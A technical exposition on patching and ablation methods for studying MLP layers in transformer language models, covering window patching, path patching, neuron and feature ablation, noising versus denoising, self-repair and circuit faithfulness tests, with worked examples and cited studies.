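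The single-layer effects peaked only weakly, at layer 15. Much of the peak in a window plot comes from adding these effects together, since a wider window restores more layers. The summed single-layer effects reach 57% to 71% of the height of the peaks from restoring the layers jointly, and interaction between the layers accounts for the rest.

Zhang and Nanda propose two explanations for the interaction. The layers in a window may together carry out a computation that none can do alone, such as a large boost to the correct answer. Alternatively, the joint patch may stop corrupted information from passing between layers inside the window. When a researcher restores only layer 15, layer 16 still reads a mostly corrupted stream, and its output may counteract the effect of restoring layer 15.

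Suppose restoring layer 15 directly adds 1 to the logit difference but also changes layer 16's output, which subtracts 0.4, so layer 15's single score is 0.6. Restoring layer 16 alone adds 0.5. The single scores sum to 1.1, but restoring both layers adds 1.5, because layer 16's output is fixed at its clean value and no longer changes when layer 15 is restored. The joint effect is 1.36 times the sum of the single scores, close to the ratio Zhang and Nanda measured for windows of three layers.

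If layer 16 instead amplifies the repair by 0.5, the single score for layer 15 is 1.5 and the sum is 2.0, while the joint effect is still 1.5. The sum counts layer 16's contribution twice, in its own score and in layer 15's.

*Accordion* (2026) reports a shortfall of this kind in a model that runs some of its layers a second time. Removing everything that layers 7, 8 and 9 added on their second pass, one layer at a time, gave loss increases that summed to 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token (nats are the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Removing all three layers' contributions together raised the loss by only 8.07 thousandths. The increase from joint removal was 15% to 33% of the sum across four sets of three adjacent layers, and 96% to 103% across four sets of spaced-out layers. These figures cover attention outputs as well as MLP outputs, and *Accordion* does not identify the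 mechanism. The results do suggest that single-layer scores are least likely to add up to the joint effect when the layers are neighbours, as they always are in a sliding window.

Windows also make it harder to tell which layer causes an effect. If only layer 17 mattered, all ten of the ten-layer windows containing it would get the same score, and the plot would show a plateau ten layers wide, about a fifth of the depth of a 48-layer model. A window's result supports a claim about the window as a whole, which is how Zhang and Nanda advise reading it.

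Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and trying windows of adjacent layers only when the single-layer effects seem small. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting coarse and then going finer. For MLP layers, the two approaches work well together, even though they start at opposite ends. Replacing all the MLP layers at once shows whether they have a combined effect, and replacing them one at a time shows whether that effect is concentrated in one layer. Windows are worth running when the total effect is large and the single-layer effects do not account for it.

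The layers in a group need not be adjacent. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J adds two numbers below 100. They ran the model on a sum with a different first number, restored MLP outputs at the last token to their values for the original sum, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. They ranked the 28 MLP layers by the effect of restoring each one alone, then restored the top layers together. Eleven layers (14 to 27, except 15, 24 and 25) were enough for 95% of the effect of restoring all 28. This ranking is an efficient way to find a sufficient group, but it tends to leave out layers that matter only in combination with others, because restoring one of them alone has little effect.

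### One token position at a time

Ablating a whole MLP layer replaces its output at every position in the prompt. Ablating one position at a time shows where in the text the layer's output affects the result, but it takes 168 runs instead of 12 for a 14-token prompt in GPT-2 small, and the prompts must line up word for word.

The estimated importance of MLPs at different subject tokens depends on the performance measure. With token replacement, Zhang and Nanda found that the effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. They saw the same tendency with other window sizes and in GPT-J.

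The nonlinear relation between logits and probability could produce such a gap. Suppose the right answer competes with one alternative and starts 3 logits behind, with a probability of 4.7%. Patching the last subject token adds 3 logits and raises the probability to 50%. Patching either of two middle tokens adds 1 logit and raises it to 11.9%. By logit difference, the last token's effect is 1.5 times the total for the middle tokens. By probability, it is more than three times that total, because the first logit or two raise such a low probability less than the third does. A plot of probabilities can therefore make an effect spread over several tokens look concentrated in one.

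Position matters even more when a prompt mixes different kinds of input. Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, zeroed MLP outputs in Gemma-4-12B, a 48-layer model that reads images and text. The task was to locate a marked liver lesion in CT scans. The prompts had 2,400 to 3,600 tokens, of which 2,100 to 3,200 were image tokens. With nothing replaced, the average loss on 80 test answers was 0.653.

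| MLP layers zeroed | Positions | Change in loss | Answers that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–21 | Image tokens | +0.044 | 49 of 80 |
| 19–21 | Text tokens | +0.678 | 80 of 80 |
| 19–21 | All tokens | +0.696 | 80 of 80 |
| 4–6 | Image tokens | +0.621 | 80 of 80 |
| 28–30 | Image tokens | −0.045 | 23 of 80 |
| 40–42 | Image tokens | +0.377 | 80 of 80 |

Zeroing layers 19 to 21 at every position would have a large effect on an image task, but nearly all of that effect comes from the text tokens, which are a small minority. A researcher who ran only this ablation might wrongly conclude that these layers process the image. Other MLP layers do matter at image tokens, where the task depends heavily on layers 4 to 6.

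The contrast arises partly because MLP outputs at text and image tokens reach the answer by different routes. The text tokens include the positions from which the model predicts its answer, so an MLP output at those positions can directly affect the logits. An MLP output at an image token can affect the answer only through a later attention head. Lee also used zero ablation, so the scores include the effect of removing any fixed offset that later layers rely on. The test covers one task and a model that had not yet been trained on it.

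Lee also zeroed layers 19, 20 and 21 one at a time at the image tokens. The loss changed by +0.003, −0.058 and −0.002. These changes sum to −0.057, which suggests that the model would do slightly better without all three outputs, but removing them together made it slightly worse. The differences are small, and the joint removal worsened only 49 of the 80 answers, so this is weak evidence of redundancy. It still illustrates how poorly a sum of single-layer scores can predict a joint effect, even its direction.

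### Connections and the direct effect

Replacing an MLP layer's output changes the input to every later component. Path patching replaces the output for only some of those components. Wang and colleagues introduced it in the IOI study, where they used it to find the attention heads that directly affect the logits.

1. They ran the model on an IOI prompt and on the matching ABC prompt and saved the activations from both runs.
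2. They ran the IOI prompt again with the component's output from the ABC prompt in place of its own. They held all other attention heads at the outputs saved from the first IOI run, so that those heads could not react to the change.
3. They measured how far the logit difference moved.

To test the connection from one component to a later one, they recorded the input the later component would have received in step 2. They then ran the IOI prompt again with that input in place and let everything after that component run normally.

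In step 2, the heads stay fixed but the model recomputes the MLP layers. If a head writes to the residual stream and a later MLP layer turns that output into a higher logit for "Mary", the whole gain counts as the head's direct effect. This suits a study of heads, but it hides the MLP layers' contribution. To isolate the part of the effect that reaches the output without passing through any later layer, a researcher must also hold the later MLP layers fixed.

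Wang and colleagues also ran path patching on each MLP layer and reported the results alongside the knockouts. They call the knockout results indirect effects, but the usual term is total effects. Subtracting the direct effect measured by path patching from the knockout score would not cleanly isolate the indirect effect, because their path patching uses outputs from individual ABC prompts and their knockouts use averages over many.

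The distinction between total and direct effects matters for MLP0. Ablating it lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to about −1.1, a total effect of more than 4. Nearly all of this effect must pass through later layers, as we would expect of a second embedding. MLP0's outputs at the names can't affect the prediction directly, because the prediction comes from the last position. At that position, an IOI prompt and an ABC prompt from the same template contain the same word, such as "to", so MLP0's output there differs only because of what the first attention layer has brought in.

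Path patching can also distinguish arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two such arrangements. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads A and boosts or dampens the signal. Replacing A or B changes the output in both arrangements, but patching the direct connection from A to the output changes it only in the second.

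Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when GPT-J does addition, MLP layers 14 to 18 at the last token affect the logits mostly indirectly, while a larger share of the effect of layers 19 to 27 is direct. The earlier layers seem to work out a representation of the answer, which the later ones turn into a prediction. Measuring only direct effects would have greatly understated the contribution of layers 14 to 18, while measuring only total effects would have shown that both groups were important but not how they differed.

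A direct effect can also be larger than the total effect if later layers offset part of the change. The choice of patching direction can affect whether this compensation is visible.

### Single neurons and learned features

An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons plus a bias:

m = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ + b₂

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is the vector that the neuron writes to the stream. Apart from the final normalisation, the layer's direct effect on the logit difference is the sum of its neurons' direct contributions. Large contributions with opposite signs can cancel, so a layer can look negligible when ablated whole even though it contains influential neurons. If one neuron adds 2.0 to the logit difference, another subtracts 1.8 and the rest contribute nothing, zeroing the whole layer lowers the logit difference by only 0.2. Zeroing the first neuron alone lowers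 it by 2.0, and zeroing the second alone raises it by 1.8.

Conversely, testing neurons one at a time can miss a large combined effect. If each of the 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 small layer added 0.001 to the logit difference on IOI, a search through single neurons would find nothing, but the layer would contribute 3.07, nearly as much as the model's total logit difference.

Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, ablated the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small both as a whole and by neuron, on about 500,000 tokens of encyclopedia text. Zeroing the whole layer raised perplexity by 16.9%. The increase varied with the activity of seven neurons that are active for most tokens. It was 10.1% where all seven were active and 43.3% where none was. Another neuron, number 2123, was active on 0.5% of the tokens in the first group and 94.7% of those in the second.

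Zeroing neuron 2123 alone had no measurable effect, changing perplexity by less than 0.1% in every group, although the neuron had looked like the most important one. No attention head or MLP layer comes after this layer, so nothing later could have compensated for the loss. The neuron's activity indicates when the layer is needed, but many other neurons together produce the layer's effect. Balogh suggests that the neurons' outputs roughly cancel when all seven of the usual neurons are active. The layer's output had an average length of 70 units in that case, compared with 194 when none of the seven was active. The pattern did not reappear in GPT-2 medium or large, so it may be specific to the small model. The mismatch between a neuron's activity and its effect is relevant more generally, because many studies select neurons by when they are active.

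Testing every neuron separately is expensive. GPT-J has 28 MLP layers with 16,384 neurons each, about 459,000 in all. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore used attribution patching, which estimates each effect from a gradient:

effect of neuron i ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient of the score with respect to that activation

One backward pass gives the gradients for all the neurons. The estimate is exact if the score changes linearly as the activation moves from one value to the other; otherwise, it can be far off.

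One experiment kept the top 1% of a model's neurons, 4,587 in all, and mean-ablated the rest. The model still completed 80% of the prompts correctly. Because the other 99% were ablated together, this is much stronger evidence than 450,000 small scores from ablating each neuron alone would have been. But mean ablation leaves each neuron's average output in place, so the result does not mean that the model could add with only 1% of its neurons.

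The neurons followed the same division as the layers. Up to layer 18, the inputs to the top neurons depended mainly on the two numbers in the sum. From layer 19 onwards, those inputs depended mainly on the answer, and the neurons acted more directly on the logits. This agreement makes it less likely that the layer scores obscure very different behavior among individual neurons.

Lee's results on Gemma are a reason to be cautious about gradient-based estimates. The gradient grew by a median factor of 21 as it passed back from layer 21 to layer 11, but by only about 7 when Lee blocked the route through the MLP outputs at image tokens in layers 19 to 21. Removing those same outputs had little effect on the model's performance. Lee was studying how to train the model and did not use attribution patching, but an estimate based on such gradients could rank the neurons in these layers far too high.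 The top of a gradient-based ranking is therefore worth checking with real ablations.

A neuron is not always a natural unit, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore also list the features of sparse autoencoders among the things a researcher can patch. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For an MLP output, this gives

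m = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c + e

where each dⱼ is a learned direction, fⱼ is its strength on this input, c is a constant and e is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. To ablate feature j, a researcher subtracts fⱼdⱼ from the layer's output and leaves everything else alone, including e. Inserting the autoencoder's own version of the output instead would drop e as well, and the score would then include damage that has nothing to do with the feature.

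Kantamneni and Tegmark patched a hand-designed feature. They fitted the residual stream at each number's position as a combination of nine functions of the number: the number itself, and sine and cosine waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On addition, restoring the whole stream at the best layer raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34, and restoring only the fitted part raised it by 7.21. When the task was to tell whether a number is odd or even, the fitted part did slightly better than the whole stream, 1.11 against 0.98. A part can score higher than the whole if the remainder lowers the score, which is also how a single neuron can score higher than its layer.

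## Choosing the direction of patching and allowing for compensation

A researcher may detect an MLP layer's importance by patching in one direction between the clean and corrupted runs but miss it by patching in the other. The layer's score also depends on later layers, whose outputs often change in ways that offset the patch's effect.

### Necessary and sufficient outputs

Noising puts a corrupted output into a clean run to test whether the clean output is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean output into a corrupted run to test whether that output is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, illustrating this with two three-component circuits in which only the last component, C, feeds the output.

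Suppose A is an attention head, B is an MLP layer and C is a later MLP layer. In the AND circuit, C gives the right answer only if it receives correct signals from both A and B. In the OR circuit, either signal is enough.

| Patched component | AND, noising | AND, denoising | OR, noising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | Breaks | No effect | No effect | Restores |
| MLP layer B | Breaks | No effect | No effect | Restores |
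| MLP layer C | Breaks | Restores | Breaks | Restores |

Denoising misses layer B in the AND circuit because head A is still corrupted. Noising, zero ablation and mean ablation all miss it in the OR circuit because head A is still clean.

Noising and denoising give the same effect when signals add. If the logit difference is 1.5a + 1.5b, where each signal is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, both directions give layer B an effect of 1.5. If the two effects differ, then B's effect depends on the state of something else. A larger effect under noising suggests that B works together with another component, while a larger effect under denoising suggests that another component can replace it.

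Denoising tends to find too few components and noising too many. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow prompt changes for exploring a model, and these help with both problems.

### Why denoising a late MLP restores earlier work

In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented circuits, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next MLP layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words.

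Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are all necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel", so restoring the neuron also brings the head's contribution into the corrupted run. Restoring the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing.

The same holds for any late MLP layer. Its clean output depends on the clean outputs of the layers before it, so successful denoising shows that the layer's output carries the needed information, but not that the layer produced it. Meng and colleagues' causal tracing has this weakness. They partly made up for it with a further experiment that tested whether the MLP outputs are necessary by holding them at their corrupted values.

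A researcher can also recover the earlier steps by corrupting one word at a time. If only "Nobel" becomes a random word, restoring the head's output brings back "Prize", since "Peace" is already there. If only "Peace" changes, restoring the head's output does not help. The head must therefore carry information about the first word.

Path patching shows how much of the circuit each patching direction tests. Denoising succeeds after restoring just two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron. Noising everything else preserves the behaviour only if the connection from the head to the neuron also stays clean. Denoising can therefore succeed by restoring only a cross-section of the circuit, a set of points that all the relevant information passes through, while noising tests the whole circuit.

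### The Hydra effect and erasure by late MLPs

Trained models contain structures that resemble OR circuits. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that contribute more to the right name when researchers ablate the main name movers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in whole layers. They ran 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", through a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured two effects of each attention and MLP layer on the logit of the model's favoured token.

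- For the direct effect, they took the layer's output at the last position and passed it straight through the final normalisation and the unembedding.
- For the total effect, they resample-ablated the layer at that position with its outputs on 15 other prompts from the same dataset and averaged the results.

In most layers the direct effect was larger than the total effect. This is unexpected because an ablation also deprives later layers of information. The two measures were also poorly correlated except near the end of the model. Ablating an MLP layer that directly adds 1 to the favoured token's logit may thus lower that logit by much less than 1.

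To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured every later layer's direct effect again after each ablation. After they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the favoured token. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers normally lower the favoured token's logit (McGrath and colleagues call this erasure), but they lowered it less after an ablation.

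For attention layers in the middle of the model, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the MLP layers. DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Dropout therefore cannot be the general explanation for backups, although Wang and colleagues had suggested it was.

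Erasure and backups can produce the same ablation score for different reasons. The example below is a variation on the toy models McGrath and colleagues use to separate them. In both models, an MLP layer adds 1 to the correct answer's logit. In the first model, a later layer erases 70% of whatever the MLP layer adds. In the second, a later layer adds 0.7, but only if the MLP layer fails. The table gives the sum of the two layers' contributions.

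| Run | Later layer erases | Later layer is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Clean, first layer's output replaced | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 |
| Corrupted | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Corrupted, first layer's output restored | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

In both models, the first layer has a direct effect of 1 and a noising score of 0.3. With erasure, the noising score is correct, because the layer's output added only 0.3 to the final logit. With a backup, the layer supplied the whole logit, so the noising score understates its contribution. Denoising distinguishes the two cases, giving an effect of 0.3 with erasure and 1 with a backup, provided that the backup adds nothing useful on a corrupted prompt.

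Erasure also affects the score of the layer that does the erasing. Ablating that layer in the clean run raises the correct answer's logit by 0.7, so the layer looks harmful. If the researcher has already ablated the first layer, ablating the erasing layer changes nothing.

Compensation usually leaves part of the effect visible. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that 30% of a large effect is still fairly large, so important components should stand out. The risk of error is greater when comparing layers of moderate importance, since one may score lower than another only because later layers compensate more for its ablation.

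### Normalisation and single neurons

Some compensation occurs without any change in later attention heads or MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several families of models on general text. They found that compensation was common but very uneven. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and larger than the head's direct effect on another. Part of it came from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length. If an ablation changes this divisor to S′ and nothing else responds, the correct token's logit changes by

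Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the original logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's direct effect.

Removing a component tends to shrink the divisor because components often write in similar directions. Suppose the stream has length 10, and an MLP layer's output has length 3 and a cosine of 0.5 to the stream. Removing the output leaves a vector of length √(100 − 30 + 9), or 8.9, so normalisation makes everything else in the stream about 12.5% larger. If the output is instead replaced with one of length 3 from another prompt, at right angles to what remains, the stream's length is 9.4 and everything else grows by 6.6%. A mean output is usually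 shorter than a single output, so it tends to restore less of the length.

Rushing and Nanda's measurements follow this order. They tested one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The divisor shrank on 90.66% of those tokens under random resampling, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, normalisation made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had contributed positively to it.

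These measurements concern heads and the final normalisation. Zero-ablating an MLP layer may have a larger effect, because a whole layer can write a much longer vector than a single head. The ablation also changes the normalised input to every later attention and MLP layer. Zeroing the massive activations in Llama 2 7B is an extreme case.

Rescaling at the output multiplies all logit differences by the same factor, so it changes the size of an importance score but not which of two answers has the higher logit. Rushing and Nanda suggest either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation by reusing the intact run's divisor in the ablated run.

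They also traced erasure to single neurons. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer and looked at the tokens on which that layer compensated most. The neuron with the largest compensation usually opposed the correct token in the intact model and opposed it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually favoured the correct token, so measuring its direct effect as a single number would have hidden the erasure.

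A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. In Llama 7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron made up at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons differ between prompts. For the Pythia head, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens. A researcher therefore can't remove erasure from an experiment by disabling a fixed handful of neurons.

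### Ablation as a dose of one signal

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like compensation is opposition already present in the intact model. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer.

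Let a be a core neuron's activation on one prompt and a′ its activation on the partner prompt. The midpoint is c = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is d = a′ − a. Replacing the activation with any value v then amounts to a dose

λ(v) = 2(c − v) / d

The neuron's own activation has a dose of 1, the partner's activation has a dose of −1, and the midpoint between them has a dose of 0. Invented example (a) shows where the usual replacements fall on this scale for a layer that adds 10 + t, where t is +1 or −1.

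| Replacement | Dose | When t = +1 | When t = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean, ā | 2(c − ā)/d | 0 | 0 |
| Output from the partner prompt | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | 2c/d | −10 | 10 |

These doses are the same size as the margins in the original example, because the reader's response there was proportional to the signal. A random draw from prompts of both kinds gives a dose of 1 or −1.

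In real neurons, mean ablation has an average dose of 0 when there are equal numbers of true and false statements, but the dose on a single pair can be large if the contrast is small. Ahmad and colleagues measured doses as far from 0 as 5.1, and they call doses between −1 and 1 the natural range. When they mean-ablated two name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, the dose fell outside that range on 8% of the prompt pairs for one head and 40% for the other. A standard ablation therefore gives each prompt a different dose, which the researcher doesn't choose.

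Ahmad and colleagues set the dose deliberately and measured how much later neurons, and other directions in the outputs of later heads and MLP layers, contributed to the answer. Within the natural range, they describe each contribution with a straight line:

contribution = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is the contribution at dose 0 and γ is the slope. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these, called counterweights, the slope was negative, so the contribution rose as the core's signal fell. In the other 16, called relays, the contribution rose and fell with the signal.

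One counterweight is a neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B. On true statements, the fitted line gives it a contribution of −2.9 logits in the intact model, −1.8 at dose 0 and −0.6 at dose −1. Someone who compared only the intact model with the model at dose 0 would see the contribution rise by 1.1 logits and might conclude that the neuron reacted to the ablation. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the neuron opposed the core in the same proportion throughout, and the ablation left it less to oppose.

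The erasing layer in the toy model fits this account exactly, since it always subtracts 70% of the signal. A backup that is inactive until another layer fails would not fit, because its contribution would stay flat up to some threshold and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues measured steady responses in most of the directions they tested, which is evidence against such a threshold in those directions. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted 65% to 91% of the variance at the two doses halfway between, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues also found the pattern in the IOI circuit, where seven of the ten later heads that the ablation could affect responded roughly linearly, with reliable negative slopes.

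"Standing opposition" does not describe every counterweight quite accurately, because a negative slope means only that the contribution rises as the core's signal falls. Some of the 52 directions supported the right answer in the intact model and supported it more strongly after the core lost its signal.

The evidence for a straight line is also limited. A slightly curved line predicted the responses at intermediate doses better. Beyond a dose of −1 the responses level off, so the formula does not predict the effect of a zero ablation with a dose in that range. Most of the results come from one true-or-false task, and the directions were chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays therefore may not hold elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that are truly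 dormant until an ablation activates them.

They found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes in the three counterweights they examined. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda, because swapping a neuron's activation for its partner's value does not necessarily shrink the residual stream, while deleting the activation tends to.

Applying the idea to a whole MLP layer is harder because the layer's output carries many signals, and replacing it changes all of them at once. In Ahmad and colleagues' extension to several signals, each later component receives its own dose, depending on which part of the output it reads. A whole-layer ablation therefore has no single dose, and two later layers may respond to it as if to different interventions.

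### Finding backups by ablating them jointly

A dormant backup gets a score of zero when ablated alone, as does a component that does nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, distinguish the two by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary components. Each candidate's score is

growth = size of its effect with the primary set removed − size of its effect in the intact model

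They measure the size of an effect as the variance of the changes in all the logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. The method requires no correct answer and takes about two runs per candidate.

In the toy models, ablating the backup changes the logit by 0 when the first layer is intact and by 0.7 when it has been ablated, so the backup's growth is positive. For the eraser, the change drops from 0.7 to 0, so its growth is negative. The method therefore distinguishes the two arrangements, even though the first layer has the same noising score in both.

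Gong and colleagues tested it on IOI in GPT-2 small, with the three main name movers as the primary set. Zero-ablating those heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, largely because eight known backup heads compensated, with their combined direct contribution rising from 0.57 to 1.68. The task was to find these eight among the 141 heads outside the primary set. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing would score 0.5.

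| Replacement value | Ranking by single ablation | Ranking by growth |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Random resample | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Gaussian values with matching mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

Changing the replacement value shifts single-ablation results by up to 0.150, but growth results by only up to 0.033. Zero is the worst choice for both. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation, the growth score under zero ablation rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of other heads became negative. Normalisation had therefore been making some unrelated heads look like backups.

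The choice of primary set matters far more. When Gong and colleagues replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. So the method finds backups for a particular set of components, and the researcher has to know which set to remove. Even with the right set, only four of the eight highest-ranked heads under zero ablation were known backups, although some of the others may compensate too.

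Ranking candidates by growth does not show that they compensate, so Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the eight known backups at their outputs from the intact run. With the backups unable to respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

They also scaled the name movers down in steps of a quarter. The backups' outputs grew almost evenly, from 1.00 to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times their original size. This agrees with Ahmad and colleagues' finding that responses are proportional, and it suggests that these backups respond gradually rather than turning on only when the main heads fail.

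When an MLP layer has a large direct effect but a small ablation score, a researcher can use that layer as the primary set and test each later layer for growth. Gong and colleagues' main results are for attention heads, so the accuracy in the table may not apply to whole MLP layers. A late MLP layer may also contain both backup and erasing neurons, whose opposite changes could give the layer a growth score near zero. Testing groups of neurons within the layer would reduce that risk but require more runs.

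## Testing a whole circuit when MLPs are left running, kept or replaced

Researchers must decide how to treat the MLP layers before they test a whole circuit's faithfulness, and the same circuit can pass or fail depending on their choice.

### Three treatments of an MLP layer

Researchers can exempt an MLP layer from the test and leave it running, include it in the circuit and keep it, or exclude it from the circuit and replace its output.

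An exempt MLP layer recomputes its output instead of keeping the original, and its input now includes replaced outputs from heads outside the circuit. If the layer depends on one of those heads, the score falls, so the test can still show that the circuit is missing a head. Since the test never removes an MLP layer, it can't show whether the circuit is missing one.

Suppose head A adds 1 to the logit difference and an MLP layer uses A's output to add another 3, so the full model's logit difference is 4. The MLP layer's average output adds nothing to the logit difference.

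| Treatment of the MLP layer | Components listed in the circuit | Logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Head A | 4 | 100% |
| Member | Head A and the MLP layer | 4 | 100% |
| Outside | Head A | 1 | 25% |

The model performs the same computation in the first two rows. But when the MLP layer is exempt, the whole result is attributed to head A, although three quarters of it comes from the MLP layer, which isn't listed in the circuit.

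Counting whole MLP layers as part of a circuit has a drawback too, since a model may need the same layers for almost everything it does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* built circuits for six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. With one of the paper's two methods for choosing components, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. A circuit made up mostly of MLP layers can therefore pass a test without identifying anything specific to the task.

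A test can reveal that a circuit is missing an MLP layer only if it replaces the MLP layers outside the circuit. However, some replacements, such as replacing the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP layer with its mean, do damage whichever circuit is being tested.

### The IOI circuit, with every MLP layer running

Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLP layers except in a short appendix. To measure faithfulness, they mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, and the circuit's heads at positions where the circuit does not use them, but left all 12 MLP layers running. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of the original difference.

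More precisely, 26 heads and 12 MLP layers together recovered 87%. The heads could not have done this alone, because knocking out all the MLP layers after the first makes the logit difference negative. Wang and colleagues also describe the circuit as 1.1% of the model's pairs of heads and token positions, but this figure excludes the MLP layers.

Even for heads, a high recovery does not show that the circuit contains the right ones. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer, and it came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. They therefore added a test of completeness, in which they removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the results should stay close. They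 did for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09. This test did not cover the MLP layers either.

### The greater-than circuit, with MLP layers at its centre

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 32. If YY is the two-digit start year and p(y) is the probability of the two-digit year y, their main measure is

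probability difference = Σ p(y) for y > YY − Σ p(y) for y ≤ YY

It runs from −1 to 1, and the full model averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts.

The corrupted prompts have 01 as the last two digits of the start year. On these prompts, a component that normally makes years after 1732 more likely instead makes years after 1701 more likely, including some that are wrong for the original prompt. The rest of the sentence stays the same, including the noun and the century, so this replacement cannot detect a component that only makes a two-digit number likely.

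Hanna and colleagues considered all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers as candidates for the circuit. They used path patching to replace each component's direct contribution to the logits at the last position. The largest effects came from MLP layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) and one head in layer 9. They then traced the inputs of those MLP layers and found that the layers relied heavily on each other and on seven heads in layers 5 to 9.

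The heads attend to the start year and raise the logit of that same year, so they pass the year on without comparing it with anything. MLP layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of later years. MLP layer 11 raises the logits of roughly the first 50 years after the start year, and MLP layer 8 mainly provides input to the other three layers. The table shows how much performance fell when Hanna and colleagues replaced only a layer's direct contribution to the logits, or only its contribution through later MLP layers in the circuit.

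| MLP layer | Direct contribution replaced | Contribution through later MLPs replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP layer 11 can only affect the output directly. In MLP layer 10, most neurons had almost no effect when replaced one at a time. None of the important neurons could compute greater-than alone, but the ten most important could roughly compute it together.

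Hanna and colleagues tested the whole circuit by feeding information from the 01 prompt through every connection outside it. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they instead gave the circuit the 01 prompt and everything else the original prompt, the difference fell to −36.6%. A model that spread its probability evenly over the years 00 to 99 would average about −2%, so the 01 prompt must have removed the right year and supplied a misleading one.

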